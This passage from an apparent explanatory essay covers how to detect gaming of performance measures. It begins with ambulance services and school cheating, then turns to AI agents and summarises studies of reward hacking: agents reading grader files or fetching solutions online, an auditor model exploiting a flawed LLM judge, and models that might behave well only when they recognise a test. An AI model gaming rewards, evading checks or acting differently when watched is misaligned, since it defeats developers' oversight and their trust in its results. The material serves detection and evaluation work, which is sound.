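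A service that expects a density test can avoid leaving a spike at the limit by spreading out its false times, or by gaming something other than the recorded times. The share of emergency calls that services placed in category A ranged from less than 10 per cent to more than 50, so a service had room to move difficult calls out of the category. Bevan and Hood also report strong allegations that some services moved depots from the countryside to towns, which raises the overall percentage of calls reached within the limit even when the records are accurate. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

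Anyone who repeats the test needs to check whether the rule has changed. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that a later review changed the limit from eight minutes to seven and based it on when the right vehicle arrives. After that change, an analyst would have to look for a spike at seven minutes.

### Patterns that honest work rarely produces

Bunching may not appear when a teacher fills in pupils' answers, because the teacher doesn't need to aim for any particular limit. In 2003 the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt published a method for detecting such cheating in Chicago's public schools. It used every pupil's answer to every question and each class's scores in neighbouring years.

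The method combines two signs. One is a jump in a class's scores in one year followed by a fall, as would happen if the pupils had never learned the material. The other is an unlikely pattern of answers, such as many pupils in the same class giving an identical run of answers, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Each sign can also have innocent causes. A lucky class's scores also rise and then fall back, and pupils with the same teacher may make the same mistakes.

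Requiring both signs removes most of these false alarms. Suppose a city flags classes that are in the top 5 per cent on both. If the signs are unrelated among honest classes, about one honest class in 400 will meet this test by chance, or about ten in a city with 4,000 classes. An excellent teacher may produce a large gain but has no reason to produce strange answers. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year.

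The Chicago school system then checked the method in 2002 by retesting more than a hundred classrooms under closer control. Scores fell sharply in classrooms where the method had identified likely cheating. Classrooms with large gains but ordinary answers kept their gains, as did classrooms that the researchers had picked at random. Since scores held up in the random group, an effect common to all retests, such as boredom, can't explain the fall in the suspected classrooms.

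To avoid detection, a careful cheat could change scattered answers instead of a block, and choose different ones for each pupil. The telltale fall in scores would also disappear if every teacher cheated every year. Because the method is designed to detect altered answers, it would probably miss a teacher who spends months drilling old questions, although a second measure might detect the result.

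### Applying the tests to AI agents

For an AI system, a second measure can be a held-out evaluator, which is a set of tasks or a grader that the developer never uses in training. El and Zou used one when they trained models to write messages that win votes and then checked those messages for false claims. The developer compares the gain on the training score with the gain on the held-out score, which is the same computation as in Texas.

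*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of gaming with several agents. In federated learning, organisations called clients each train a shared model on their own data and send only their changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. The researchers trained a model with 30 simulated clients to recognise ten kinds of clothing. The public score covered only five kinds, and the researchers defined welfare as accuracy on the other five. In one version, 30 per cent of clients gamed the score by discarding their pictures of the five unscored kinds and fitting the model closely to the public test.

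| Accuracy | All clients honest | 30% of clients gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Public test, five scored kinds | 86.8% | 97.2% |
| All ten kinds | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| Hidden test, five unscored kinds | 89.8% | 86.2% |

The public score rose by 10 points while the hidden one fell by almost 4. If accuracy on all ten kinds is a simple average of the two halves, accuracy on new pictures of the scored kinds rose by about 6 points, so more than half of the public gain was real. Accuracy across all ten kinds also rose slightly. The result counts as a loss only because Kim and colleagues measured welfare solely by accuracy on the unscored kinds, and they acknowledge that this choice is a value judgement.

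They propose two indices for telling gaming from real improvement. The price of gaming is the share of welfare lost when clients are free to game, which here is (89.8 − 86.2)/89.8, or 4 per cent. The manipulability index is the highest ratio of score gain to welfare gain that a change in one client's behaviour can produce. A small constant is added to the welfare gain to prevent division by zero. With a constant of 0.1, a change that adds 5 points to both has a ratio of about 1, and one that adds 5 points to the score alone has a ratio of 50.

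The manipulability index has two flaws. It counts any fall in welfare as zero, so a harmless trick and a disastrous one can have the same value. It also equals zero only if no client can raise the score, even by honest improvement, so zero is the wrong target for a rule-maker.

The price-of-gaming index depends heavily on its baseline. When Kim and colleagues added noise to clients' updates to protect privacy, the index rose from about 5 to 11 per cent. Most of the increase came from the noise itself, which lowered welfare by 3.9 points even when every client was honest. The loss due to gaming grew only from 5.4 points to 6.3. A fair comparison would use honest clients with the same amount of noise, but outside a simulation, a rule-maker seldom has honest clients to compare with.

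The researchers also tested whether an audit of some clients could estimate the index, treating values above 5 per cent as suspicious. They audited a tenth, a quarter and half of the clients in six patterns of gaming. Each audit size raised one false alarm and missed no case above the threshold. The false alarms occurred where the true value was close to 5 per cent. Larger audits reduced the typical variation in the estimates from 2.2 points to 0.6, but six cases are too few to establish how often such audits give a wrong result.

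Counting scores near a threshold is also possible for AI agents, for instance when a model must score 80 per cent before its developer releases it. This would require the final scores of many comparable versions. A cluster just above 80 could mean that developers tuned versions to the test, but it would also appear if they honestly stopped training as soon as a version passed. Testing the same versions on new questions would help to distinguish the two. Short tests can also cause false alarms, because no score between 80 and 90 per cent is possible on a test with ten questions.

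An evaluator applying the Chicago method to AI systems would look for those that solve hard tasks while failing easier ones of the same kind, or that reproduce the mistakes in a published answer key. These patterns may show that a system has memorised a test. They are weaker evidence than in a classroom, because the tasks that are hard for AI systems often differ from those that are hard for people. A developer would first have to learn what errors a system makes when it hasn't memorised the test, then confirm any suspicion with a new test.

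### When agents learn about the second measure

An agent is more likely to game a second measure when the results have consequences for it and it can learn what improves them. If hospital managers could lose their jobs over the patient survey, they would have reason to influence which patients received it and when. Knowing that a measure exists doesn't by itself help an agent game it. Texas schools could know about NAEP and still not learn how to raise their pupils' scores on it.

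Kim and colleagues prove that moving weight from public tests to private ones never makes a score more manipulable, as long as clients can raise their private results only by improving welfare. They recognise that this condition is hard to meet, because clients adapt and information leaks. Each score a client receives is a clue to the private test's contents. The server can slow this learning by reporting broad bands instead of exact scores, or by waiting several rounds before reporting.

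A developer can make a hidden test less reliable by repeatedly using it to choose between models, even if no agent ever sees a question. Suppose 100 versions of a model can each answer 80 per cent of all possible questions, and the developer keeps whichever does best on 1,000 hidden ones. If the versions' errors are independent, the winner will score about 83 per cent on average, by luck. Repeating this with every generation also favours any trait that happens to suit those 1,000 questions. Testing the winner on new questions removes the 3 points gained by luck, but only if the developer doesn't use the new results to choose again.

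A language model may be able to recognise a test from its wording or setting. It could then behave well on a held-out test and still game the measure in ordinary use. The training and held-out scores would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the gaming. The developer would need outcome data from ordinary use, such as how often customers have to redo the agent's work.

Relying on hidden measures has a drawback, because honest agents also learn from feedback. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, with 30 per cent of clients gaming, reducing the public share of the score from 100 to 20 per cent narrowed the gap between score and welfare from 0.058 to 0.011. But welfare fell from 0.341 to 0.309 and the share of clients taking part fell from 67 to 60 per cent, so a rule-maker who tracked only the gap would have mistaken the change for a success.

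## Detecting gaming by changing the rule and by reading records

Results may cluster just inside a limit because agents are gaming the limit or because of something innocent, such as rounding. A rule-maker can often find out which by changing the rule for only some agents. Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, argued that governments should treat their reforms as experiments.

Suppose the health ministry randomly assigns 40 ambulance services to two equal groups. The first keeps the all-or-nothing payment for arrivals within eight minutes, and the second moves to a payment that declines with each minute. Before the change, both groups record 1.9 arrivals in the thirty seconds before eight minutes for every arrival in the thirty seconds after. A year later, the ratio is 1.8 in the first group and 1.1 in the second. Rounding and traffic affect both groups, so the sharp limit probably caused most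 of the excess just before eight minutes. The ministry still can't tell whether staff altered the times or drove faster as the limit approached. Services that expect the trial to decide the national rule also have a reason to behave unusually during it.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes similar experiments in which matched populations of AI agents work under different rules. Copies of one model match more closely than any two ambulance services because they start with identical weights. In one example, AI agents must review other papers for a scientific journal before they can submit their own. Agents could game this rule by writing superficial reviews, and researchers could measure its effect on review quality by running the same agents with and without it.

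### Changing one rule and nothing else

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and here the system is a rule. Three agents, all copies of one language model, share 12 units of resources and have up to three rounds to contribute a required amount to a common fund. Each agent has instructions to survive and become the richest. If the fund is still short after the last round, the game eliminates every remaining agent. Elimination stands for consequences such as throttling an agent or shutting it down.

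The rule under test determines who is eliminated after an earlier round falls short. One version eliminates nobody until the end, and the other four eliminate a random agent, an agent chosen by vote, the poorest agent or the richest agent. Chen combined 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 required amounts to create 228 contexts. Seven models played every context under all five rules, with four to six repetitions, for a total of 33,924 games. The prompts differed only in the part that stated the rule. The table gives the average percentage of agents eliminated.

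| Model | Nobody until the end | Random agent | Agent chosen by vote | Poorest agent | Richest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

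The difference between the best and worst rule ranged from 22 points for GPT-4.1 nano to 58 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Waiting until the end was the safest rule for six of the seven models, but it eliminated 41 per cent of agents with Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro did best when the richest agent was at risk, which was the worst rule for four of the other models.

The models' written explanations suggest why. A threat to the richest agent works if that agent responds by covering the shortfall. In the games that GPT-4.1 mini failed, however, more than half of the first-round explanations were about how to avoid finishing richest. The fund then fell just short, and the eliminated agent's wealth was lost. Under the voting rule, GPT-5.1's agents saved their resources for bargaining, and in failed games first-round payments fell to 5 per cent of the required amount.

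These percentages mix two effects, because a rule changes both what agents do and what results from the same actions. Suppose three agents have 4 units each, the fund needs 9, and every remaining agent pays 1 unit a round under either of two rules. If the rule eliminates nobody before the end, the fund reaches 9 in the third round and everyone survives. If the rule eliminates a random agent after each failed round, the fund receives 3 units, then 2, then 1, for a total of only 6, and all three agents are eliminated.

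Chen partly allows for this by comparing the models with simulated agents that cooperate as well as each rule permits, apart from occasional random payments. The comparison can mislead a rule-maker choosing between rules, because the rule that loses more agents can show the smaller gap between model and simulation. When the richest agent was at risk, GPT-4.1 mini lost 29 per cent of agents and the simulation lost 26 per cent, a gap of 3 points. When the poorest was at risk, the figures were 16 and 4 per cent, a gap of 12 points.

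### Naming who will bear the loss

Putting the poorest agent at risk was never the clear best choice in any context for any model. Depending on the model, 30 to 87 per cent of games under this rule eliminated a poorest agent. That alone doesn't show that the others were trying to get rid of it, since any shortfall eliminates whoever has least left. Some agents' explanations were more direct evidence of intent. One agent planned to pay nothing, let the poorest agent be eliminated, and then pay 12 units itself and survive alone. This was plainly a plan to shift the loss, though it couldn't have worked, because no agent in that game had more than 10 units.

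A second experiment tested targeting more cleanly by changing the game's description but not its mechanics. Chen used GPT-5.1 in 17 contexts and deleted the sentence that named who would bear the loss. In single-round games, the poorest agent was eliminated 81 per cent of the time with the sentence and 22 per cent without it. Deleting the sentence also raised average payments from 29 to 129 per cent of what the fund needed. In three-round games, replacing dramatic wording with neutral wording made little difference to the elimination rate (84 per cent against 87), and giving the agents a cooperative goal reduced it only to 68 per cent.

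Anonymity protected the poorest much less over three rounds, lowering the rate from 87 to 65 per cent. Chen concludes that it only delays targeting, because agents work out the hidden rule from the first elimination. About 65 per cent of the explanations written after that point did infer the rule. But inference can't be the main reason for the weaker protection, because most of these eliminations happened in the first round, when there was nothing to infer from. Chen also notes that agents lose less by waiting in a longer game, and this applies from the start. Anonymity also raised the share of agents eliminated by 29 percentage points when the richest agent was at risk but didn't know it.

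Chen used the models as released. They adapted to earlier rounds of a game but weren't trained on its results, so the experiment can't show what they would learn from thousands of games under one rule. A developer could test that by training copies of a model under each rule and comparing them. In Chen's procedure for approving a rule, the developer sets limits on collapse and exploitation in advance and repeats the trials whenever the model, prompt, resources or rule changes.

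### Drawing the paths to a reward

A rule with dozens of clauses allows too many experiments to run them all, so it helps to know which clauses could give an agent a reason to game the rule. Everitt and others developed causal influence diagrams for this kind of analysis. Arrows in these diagrams run from an agent's decision to the things it affects and on to its reward. Su (2026) notes in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that this analysis distinguishes instrumental control incentives from response incentives.

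A small diagram for the ambulance service starts with its decision about a call. Arrows run from the decision to the ambulance's actual arrival and to the moment the clock starts. Both of these have arrows to the recorded time, which has an arrow to the payment. The actual arrival also has an arrow to the patient's survival, but no arrow runs from survival to the payment.

The service can have an instrumental control incentive for anything on a path from its decision to its payment, because it may gain by influencing it. The start of the clock is on such a path, but survival is not. The service has a response incentive for a fact when its most profitable decision depends on that fact. Traffic changes the arrival time and therefore the payment, so the service has a reason to consider it. The payment gives the service no reason to consider the patient's condition if that affects only survival.

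An analyst can draw this diagram before anybody has gamed the rule, and can also use it to see what a remedy would do. If the telephone exchange starts the clock, the arrow from the service's decision to the clock disappears, and the only remaining path to the payment runs through the actual arrival. But the diagram won't show a loophole if the analyst leaves out the relevant arrow. For example, the service could still send a lone driver, and the diagram would show this only if it included the choice of crew. The arrows also don't show the size of an incentive, which Wang and Huang's distortion index is meant to estimate.

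### Measuring the response to an incentive

Su's incentive elasticity measures size by experiment. It compares the percentage change in a result with the percentage change in one term of the agent's contract:

ε = (ΔROI / ROI) / (Δℓ / ℓ).

ℓ is the term that changes, such as the bonus, the agent's authority to act or the amount of checking. ROI, the return on investment, is the value of the agent's successful tasks divided by their cost. To estimate ε, the rule-maker groups tasks of similar difficulty and value, then randomly assigns the tasks in each group to the old or new term. All other terms stay the same, and the trial lasts for at least one performance review. Without random assignment, a change in the mix of tasks could look like a response to the incentive.

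Su tried this on a simulated personal assistant. Raising the bonus by 50 per cent raised ROI by 1.7 per cent, an elasticity of about 0.04, which could be due to chance. Cutting the assistant's authority by 73 per cent lowered ROI by 75 per cent, an elasticity of 1.03. Su wrote the assistant's response to incentives into the simulator's equations, so these figures illustrate the method but don't estimate how real agents respond.

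An elasticity based on ROI can also be misleading about whether gaming has increased or decreased. When Su removed all checking from the simulation, the share of claimed successes that were false rose from 11.5 to 13.7 per cent. ROI also rose, by 14 per cent, because checks cost money, so a firm that looked only at ROI would have stopped checking.

To detect gaming, a rule-maker needs the elasticities of both the proxy and a second measure. Suppose the ministry raises its payment per point by 25 per cent for services chosen at random. Compared with the other services, their recorded share of fast arrivals rises by 5 per cent, an elasticity of 0.2, while the share of surveyed patients who report a short wait rises by 0.5 per cent, an elasticity of 0.02. Bad weather or a lucky year would affect both groups of services, so the ministry can rule these out as causes. It couldn't do that by comparing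 the two measures over time.

Su also tested real language models by telling them that their bonus and continued employment depended on success. They completed 86.7 per cent of 60 tasks with this message and 90 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three of the four kinds of task were too easy to leave room for improvement, so this is weak evidence that such messages do nothing. In Su's theory, a message that changes neither an agent's options nor its payoff can affect only its beliefs. Chen's deleted sentence was such a message and had a large effect, perhaps because it described a real consequence that agents could use in their plans.

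### Auditing a training run

Experiments on the rule take time, but a developer may need to find gaming while an agent is still learning. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe in *Avalon-M1* how they did this for a language model trained to work in teams. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others, and the whole team shares a reward. The model trained in 147 environments, each with tasks and a program that scores the results.

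The researchers audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They extracted a record of each session's tool results, errors and reason for ending, then ran four kinds of check.

1. They looked for events that should never happen, such as a session with two final results.
2. They counted the sessions lost to technical faults.
3. They searched commands and outputs for signs of known exploits, such as attempts to read the scoring program's files.
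4. They looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, and examined the three best sessions in each environment by rebuilding the submitted work from its editing history.

Before changing anything, they confirmed each finding in the raw logs. Over the run, they made 305 fixes in 114 collections of environment code. The table lists the problems they classed as reward hacks. An environment can appear in more than one row.

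| Problem | Environments fixed | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback gave away part of the answer | 60 | Report only correctness, scores and counts |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 | Give credit only for beating chance |
| Agents used existing software for work they had to write themselves | 15 | Inspect the work as it is built |
| Agents could find the solution in the environment or online | 14 | Remove it and restrict network access |
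| The reward favoured mere activity or passivity | 11 | Reward final results and compare them with doing nothing |
| The submitted work contained stored answers to known tests | 2 | Generate new tests each time |

One constant answer, reporting an error on every input, showed up as a cluster of scores. In that environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly the score this answer earns, which was three-quarters of the best honest score. Youden's *J*, one of the measures that Zarov and colleagues adopted, removes the reward for this. It adds the share of valid inputs accepted to the share of invalid inputs rejected and subtracts 1. If 93 of every 100 inputs are invalid, a program that rejects everything is right 93 per cent of the time, but its *J* is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Tossing a coin also scores 0 on average, and a perfect program scores 1.

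When the researchers closed one route to an exploit, agents sometimes found another. In one coding environment, agents could find the solution in later versions of the code. After the researchers removed those versions, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the solution from the internet. Those sessions averaged 0.58 points, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The audits also uncovered mistakes by the rule-makers. The researchers repaired wrong grading or broken tasks in 34 environments, and in 23 they dealt with problems such as checks that blocked honest work.

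The agents could rewrite almost any file on the machine where they worked, so Zarov and colleagues kept the reference answers and a log of every command elsewhere. They acknowledge that some checks ran on the agents' machine, where a coordinated team of agents could in principle have replaced the checking tools. They saw no sign of this, and a search of the outside log should reveal any such tampering.

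The number of fixes doesn't show how much gaming the audits missed. An exploit that left no known sign and earned an ordinary score could pass all four checks. A developer could estimate the miss rate by planting flaws without telling the auditors and counting how many they miss.

### Situations missing from the records

An auditor can't learn from logs how an agent behaves in a situation that never arose. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call situations that a new agent will often meet but the old logs rarely contain "audit blind spots". They measure the mismatch by

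Ψ = Σ d² / q,

where *d* is the share of the new agent's time that it spends on each combination of situation and action, *q* is that combination's share of the data, and the sum covers all combinations. Ψ equals 1 when the data match the agent's use exactly, and it grows without limit if the data omit something the agent does.

Suppose a new dispatch program will handle equal numbers of city and rural calls, but 90 of its 100 logged calls come from the city. If each kind of call is treated as one combination, Ψ is 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1, or about 2.8. Another 80 calls in the same proportions would leave Ψ unchanged, while 80 trial calls in rural areas would bring the total to 90 of each kind and lower Ψ to 1. Li and colleagues' method estimates an agent's average performance. It isn't designed to find gaming, and a rare exploit might hardly affect the average. But the same reasoning applies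 to a search for gaming, because more logs of routine work won't show what an agent does in situations it hasn't met.

### Auditors that learn where to look

An auditor can also be a learning agent. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to pose as a customer of a simulated flight-booking assistant and get it to break its operator's policies. The 20 policies included quoting prices only in dollars and asking for confirmation before changing a booking. The auditor saw only the conversation, while checking programs examined the assistant's full record, including its hidden use of tools.

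The auditor's reward depended on the severity of each violation. The first violation of a policy earned full credit, the second earned half, and later ones earned nothing, which removed the incentive to keep repeating an easy success. Other terms rewarded the auditor for exploring new parts of the system and for sounding like a real customer. The assistant didn't change during training.

The researchers then ran 50 new conversations with each auditor and counted how many policies the assistant broke at least once.

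| Auditor | Policies broken, original scoring | Policies broken, fixed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 1 of 20 | Not reported |
| Larger model without training | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Best trained auditors | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Larger model playing a cooperative customer | Not reported | 12 of 20 |

Training clearly helped the small model, but a cooperative customer who just tried to complete bookings exposed one more policy. A fixed set of scripted conversations exposed only one policy, unless an expert supplied the trigger for each in advance. These figures don't measure the share of all faults that an auditor detects, because nobody knows how many of the 20 policies the assistant would ever break. More than 90 per cent of the assistant's tool calls were searches, so rules about bookings rarely applied.

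The two columns differ because a language model originally judged four of the policies and judged them badly. It agreed with human annotators in only 39.6 per cent of 208 cases. One trained auditor learned to game its own reward by exploiting the model's mistakes. Between checkpoints, the number of supposed violations of the confirmation policy rose from 133 to 302, and a fixed check confirmed none of them. The researchers discovered the gaming only by comparing the model's judgments with those of people and fixed checks.

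Auditors that did well against this assistant did less well in other settings. When a different model ran the assistant, the trained auditor exposed violations of 8 of the 20 policies. On a separate customer-service test with 10 policies, training raised the number of policies with exposed violations from 2 to 3. This method also finds only violations of written policies. To find loopholes, a developer would need to check whether the policies' aims were met, such as whether customers understood what they had bought.

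### Six meanings of "auditable"

A complete log, a thorough search and an accurate prediction of future conduct are different achievements. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, separates six properties that people tend to combine under that name:

- trace integrity, meaning that the record matches what the agent did
- lossless coding, meaning that someone can reconstruct the full record from a compressed one
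- rule coverage, the share of new situations that a summary of the agent's behaviour covers
- behavioural agreement, meaning that agents act alike in new situations
- composition quality, meaning how well a policy combined from several agents' rules performs
- value-model reliability, meaning that estimates of future reward are accurate.

Liu trained eight agents on each of two simple control tasks and summarised each agent as a list of rules. On one task, two agents' lists shared on average 56 per cent of their combined rules. But in new situations the agents chose the same action only 51.4 per cent of the time, no better than chance. An auditor who compared only the lists would have expected the agents to behave much more alike.

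Liu's properties describe summaries of trained agents, but three of them also apply, a little more loosely, to tests for gaming.

| Test | Trace integrity | Coverage | Conduct in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's experiment | Settings documented, but hosted models may answer differently next time | 228 contexts of one game | Not tested outside the game |
| Su's elasticities | Strong, because others can rerun the simulator | The contract terms that Su varied | Not tested on real agents |
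| Causal influence diagram | None, because it uses no records | Only the arrows that the analyst drew | Unknown until someone observes the agent |
| Avalon-M1 audits | Strong, with command logs outside the agents' reach | 147 environments, with close reading of the best sessions | Not part of the audits |
| PROBE | Strong, with full records and repeatable checks | 11 of 20 policies | Tested with a second model and a second service |

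Lossless coding matters most for the Avalon-M1 audits because their session records leave out much of what happened. Zarov and colleagues therefore went back to the raw logs before acting. None of the five tests has the remaining two properties, because none combines several agents' rules into one policy or checks an agent's estimates of future reward.

The last column matters most to a developer who has repaired a training environment and wants to know what the agent learned before the repair. The agent may have stopped using an exploit only because it no longer works there. The developer could build a new environment with a similar flaw and see whether the agent exploits that flaw.

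## Whether diagnosis corrects gaming better than patching

A developer who finds an exploit can patch it immediately, or can first work out what makes it rewarding and then change that. SocioHack's model kept finding loopholes through a hundred rounds of patches. This doesn't show that diagnosis would have worked better, because Liu and colleagues didn't test a second group of models whose rules they corrected through diagnosis.

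### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the health ministry tries to settle the question with its 40 ambulance services. It randomly assigns 20 to a team that forbids each trick once it is discovered, and the other 20 to a team that runs diagnostics and changes the payment when the results look wrong. An AI developer could run the same experiment with copies of one model.

Both teams need the same budget and enough time. If the diagnostic team spends £2 million on patient surveys while the patching team has two lawyers and £200,000, a win for diagnosis may only show that money helps. A six-month trial would favour patches, because a patch works at once, but the services may take a year to replace the trick it forbids, and a diagnostic may need a year of data before anyone can act on it.

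The outcome measure is the hardest thing to choose. The ministry needs one that neither team has used as a signal, such as survival in hospital records, and it should withhold the figures from both teams until the trial ends. Recorded arrival times are unsuitable because the services may still be falsifying them. The patient survey is also unsuitable if the diagnostic team used it to decide when to step in, since the services under that team will have learned to do well on it. The ministry should also count how often each team blocks honest conduct.

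### Eighty firms and a legal limit

In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) compared several ways of correcting a legal limit on risk in a simulated market. He was interested in Rules-as-Code, the practice of publishing legal rules in a form that software can run. Such rules are easier to follow and test, but a firm can also use them to find out exactly how close to the limit it can go.

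Each market has 80 firms, and in every period each firm picks one of seven strategies. The table shows five of them. The numbers are design choices and don't come from a real industry.

| Strategy | Target distance inside the limit | Compliance cost | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compliance | 0.120 | 0.145 | 0.060 |
| Boundary testing | 0.028 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| Aggressive edge | 0.008 | 0.042 | 0.165 |
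| Loophole use | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.205 |
| Open non-compliance | −0.030 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

A firm that uses a loophole aims to stay further inside the limit than a firm that tests the boundary, but it does more harm. A regulator who looked only at distance from the limit would therefore focus on the less harmful one.

The firms learn by Q-learning, as Calvano's pricing programs did. Their reward is profit minus compliance and adjustment costs, expected penalties and damage to their reputation. They also copy profitable competitors, more often when the rule is precise.

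The limit starts at a risk of 0.58, and a firm counts as being at the boundary if its risk is no more than 0.045 below the limit. Conduct boundary mass is the share of firms whose actual risk is in that band, and signal boundary mass is the share whose measured risk is. Suppose ten firms all have an actual risk of 0.56. If the regulator's measurements have a typical error of 0.05, only three or four of the ten will appear in the band. If the typical error falls to 0.01, nearly all of them will, so signal boundary mass almost triples even though no firm has changed its conduct. When an agency computerises a rule and then sees firms crowding the limit, the only cause may be that its measurements have become more precise.

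The simulation compares five regimes. Two keep the rule fixed, one with a vague limit and one with a precise limit. In the third, the regulator routinely moves a precise limit and changes the audit rate when observed harm or clustering rises. In the fourth, the regulator is itself a Q-learning program that can tighten the limit, relax it, audit more, audit less or do nothing. The fifth is an "anti-gaming" design, which adds random audit margins and an outcome check to routine updating. Each regime ran 30 times for 240 periods, and the results are averages over the last 72 periods.

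| Regime | Conduct boundary mass | Signal boundary mass | Consumer harm | Loophole use | Rule churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 | 14.5% | 0 |
| Precise, fixed | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 | 11.4% | 0 |
| Precise, routine updates | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 | 12.2% | 0.244 |
| Precise, learning regulator | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 | 13.3% | 3.111 |
| Precise, anti-gaming design | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 | 12.6% | 0.200 |

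Making the rule precise moved firms closer to the limit and raised harm from 0.175 to 0.202. Measured clustering near the limit (signal boundary mass) rose nearly three times as much as real clustering (conduct boundary mass). In a separate test that improved only the measurements, measured clustering reached 0.370, while real clustering was 0.376, barely above its level under the vague rule. Most of the extra clustering the regulator saw therefore came from better measurement.

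Routine updating lowered harm to 0.194, but conduct near the limit fell by 0.002, which could easily be due to chance. Many firms settled near the new limit.

The learning regulator did better on both counts. But its rule churn, which measures how much and how often the rule changes, was 3.111, about thirteen times the figure for routine updating. Real firms would have to pay for every change. He suggests that the program may have had too little training, and says its reward didn't fully represent the value of a stable rule.

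The anti-gaming design had the lowest harm of any precise rule, 12 per cent below the fixed rule, and slightly less churn than routine updating.

### Where the improvement came from

Random audit margins vary how close to the legal limit a firm can get before it draws scrutiny, so a firm can't be sure that staying just inside the limit will keep auditors away. He recommends randomizing only the choice of whom to inspect, so that the legal limit remains public. The outcome check uses an estimate of the harm that firms cause, and can trigger an intervention even when a firm complies with the limit, but the estimate is noisy and partly delayed. The ambulance ministry could similarly review any service whose patients fare unusually badly, even if its arrival times look good.

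He removed these features one at a time in 12 further runs of each design.

| Design | Chance of an audit | Conduct boundary mass | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full anti-gaming design | 0.12 | 0.383 | 0.177 |
| Without random margins | 0.12 | 0.389 | 0.179 |
| Without the outcome check | 0.12 | 0.397 | 0.197 |
| More audits only | 0.16 | 0.408 | 0.196 |

Most of the benefit came from the outcome check. Removing it raised harm by 0.020, which left the design no better than routine updating, while removing the random margins raised harm by only 0.002. Adding a third more audits without either feature helped very little. This is consistent with the firms' strategies, because auditing compliance with a limit can't detect harmful conduct that stays within it.

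Loophole use rose slightly under the anti-gaming design, from 11.4 to 12.6 per cent, probably because other harmful strategies had become less profitable. Much of the benefit seems to come from a fall in plain law-breaking. In a variant with heavy penalties, open non-compliance fell from 48.5 per cent under the precise fixed rule to 31 per cent under the anti-gaming design. With light penalties, it fell from 55.5 to 42.9 per cent. The reduction in conduct boundary mass disappears if the band is 0.080 wide, which He attributes to the wider band including firms that comply by a comfortable margin.

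The vague fixed rule had the lowest harm, at 0.175, so the best correction only undid the harm that came from making the rule precise. In a wider test of 96 combinations of settings, precision was also much more strongly associated with harm than the outcome check was (standardised coefficients of 0.77 and −0.14). Part of this association is built into the model, which assumes that loopholes become more harmful as rules become more precise. The harm figure also leaves out the advantages of a clear rule, such as consistent advice and cheaper checks. But a ministry deciding how precisely to define an ambulance's arrival still has reason to think about gaming before it writes the definition.

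### How far the simulation settles the question

He's experiment does well on the ministry's criteria for agents and time, because every regime faces the same kind of firm for the same number of periods, with matched random seeds.

The budgets are only partly equal, because the anti-gaming design keeps the expected number of audits the same but the rate of all interventions rose from 0.041 to 0.098. A real agency would need staff to follow up each intervention, and firms would have a right to contest it. He recommends notice, reasons and a right of review for every trigger, which would add to the cost.

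The outcome is a bigger problem, because consumer harm is both the main measure of success and the signal the outcome check uses. The routine regulator also watches harm, which makes the comparison between the two less lopsided. But firms in this model can't disguise the harm they cause, so any regulator who watches harm looks good. A real firm could hide harm by discouraging complaints or settling them privately.

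None of the five regimes patches a loophole. Moving a limit from 0.58 to 0.55 affects everyone but doesn't forbid any particular trick. In this model, a patch would mean deleting loophole use from the list of strategies. It would work perfectly because the firms have only seven strategies and can't invent another, whereas SocioHack's model could always write a new plan. The simulation is therefore evidence that checking outcomes beats routinely adjusting a limit, under assumptions that favour the check, but it doesn't show whether checking outcomes beats patching.

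### Language-model diagnosis with fixed formulas

Diagnosis also raises the question of who should decide on the correction. In *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026) tested a system in which a language model assesses the situation and fixed formulas determine the response. The aim was to reduce loneliness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, among 30 elderly residents of a simulated care facility over 200 days.

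Every seven days, a small language model (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters) assesses each resident whose loneliness exceeds 0.6 and scores the priority of social events and home visits. The program averages these scores. If the average priority for visits is above 0.75, the chance that an eligible resident gets a visit rises by 0.05, to a maximum of 0.5, and the loneliness needed to qualify falls by 0.02, to a minimum of 0.4. A similar formula governs social events. Anyone can check why the policy changed in a given week, but not why the language model gave a resident a particular score.

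| Method | Average loneliness at the end |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.717 |
| Fixed policy at the starting settings | 0.674 |
| Diagnosis with one switch between two levels of social events | 0.680 |
| Diagnosis with gradual formulas | 0.607 |
| Language model chooses the settings itself | 0.687 |

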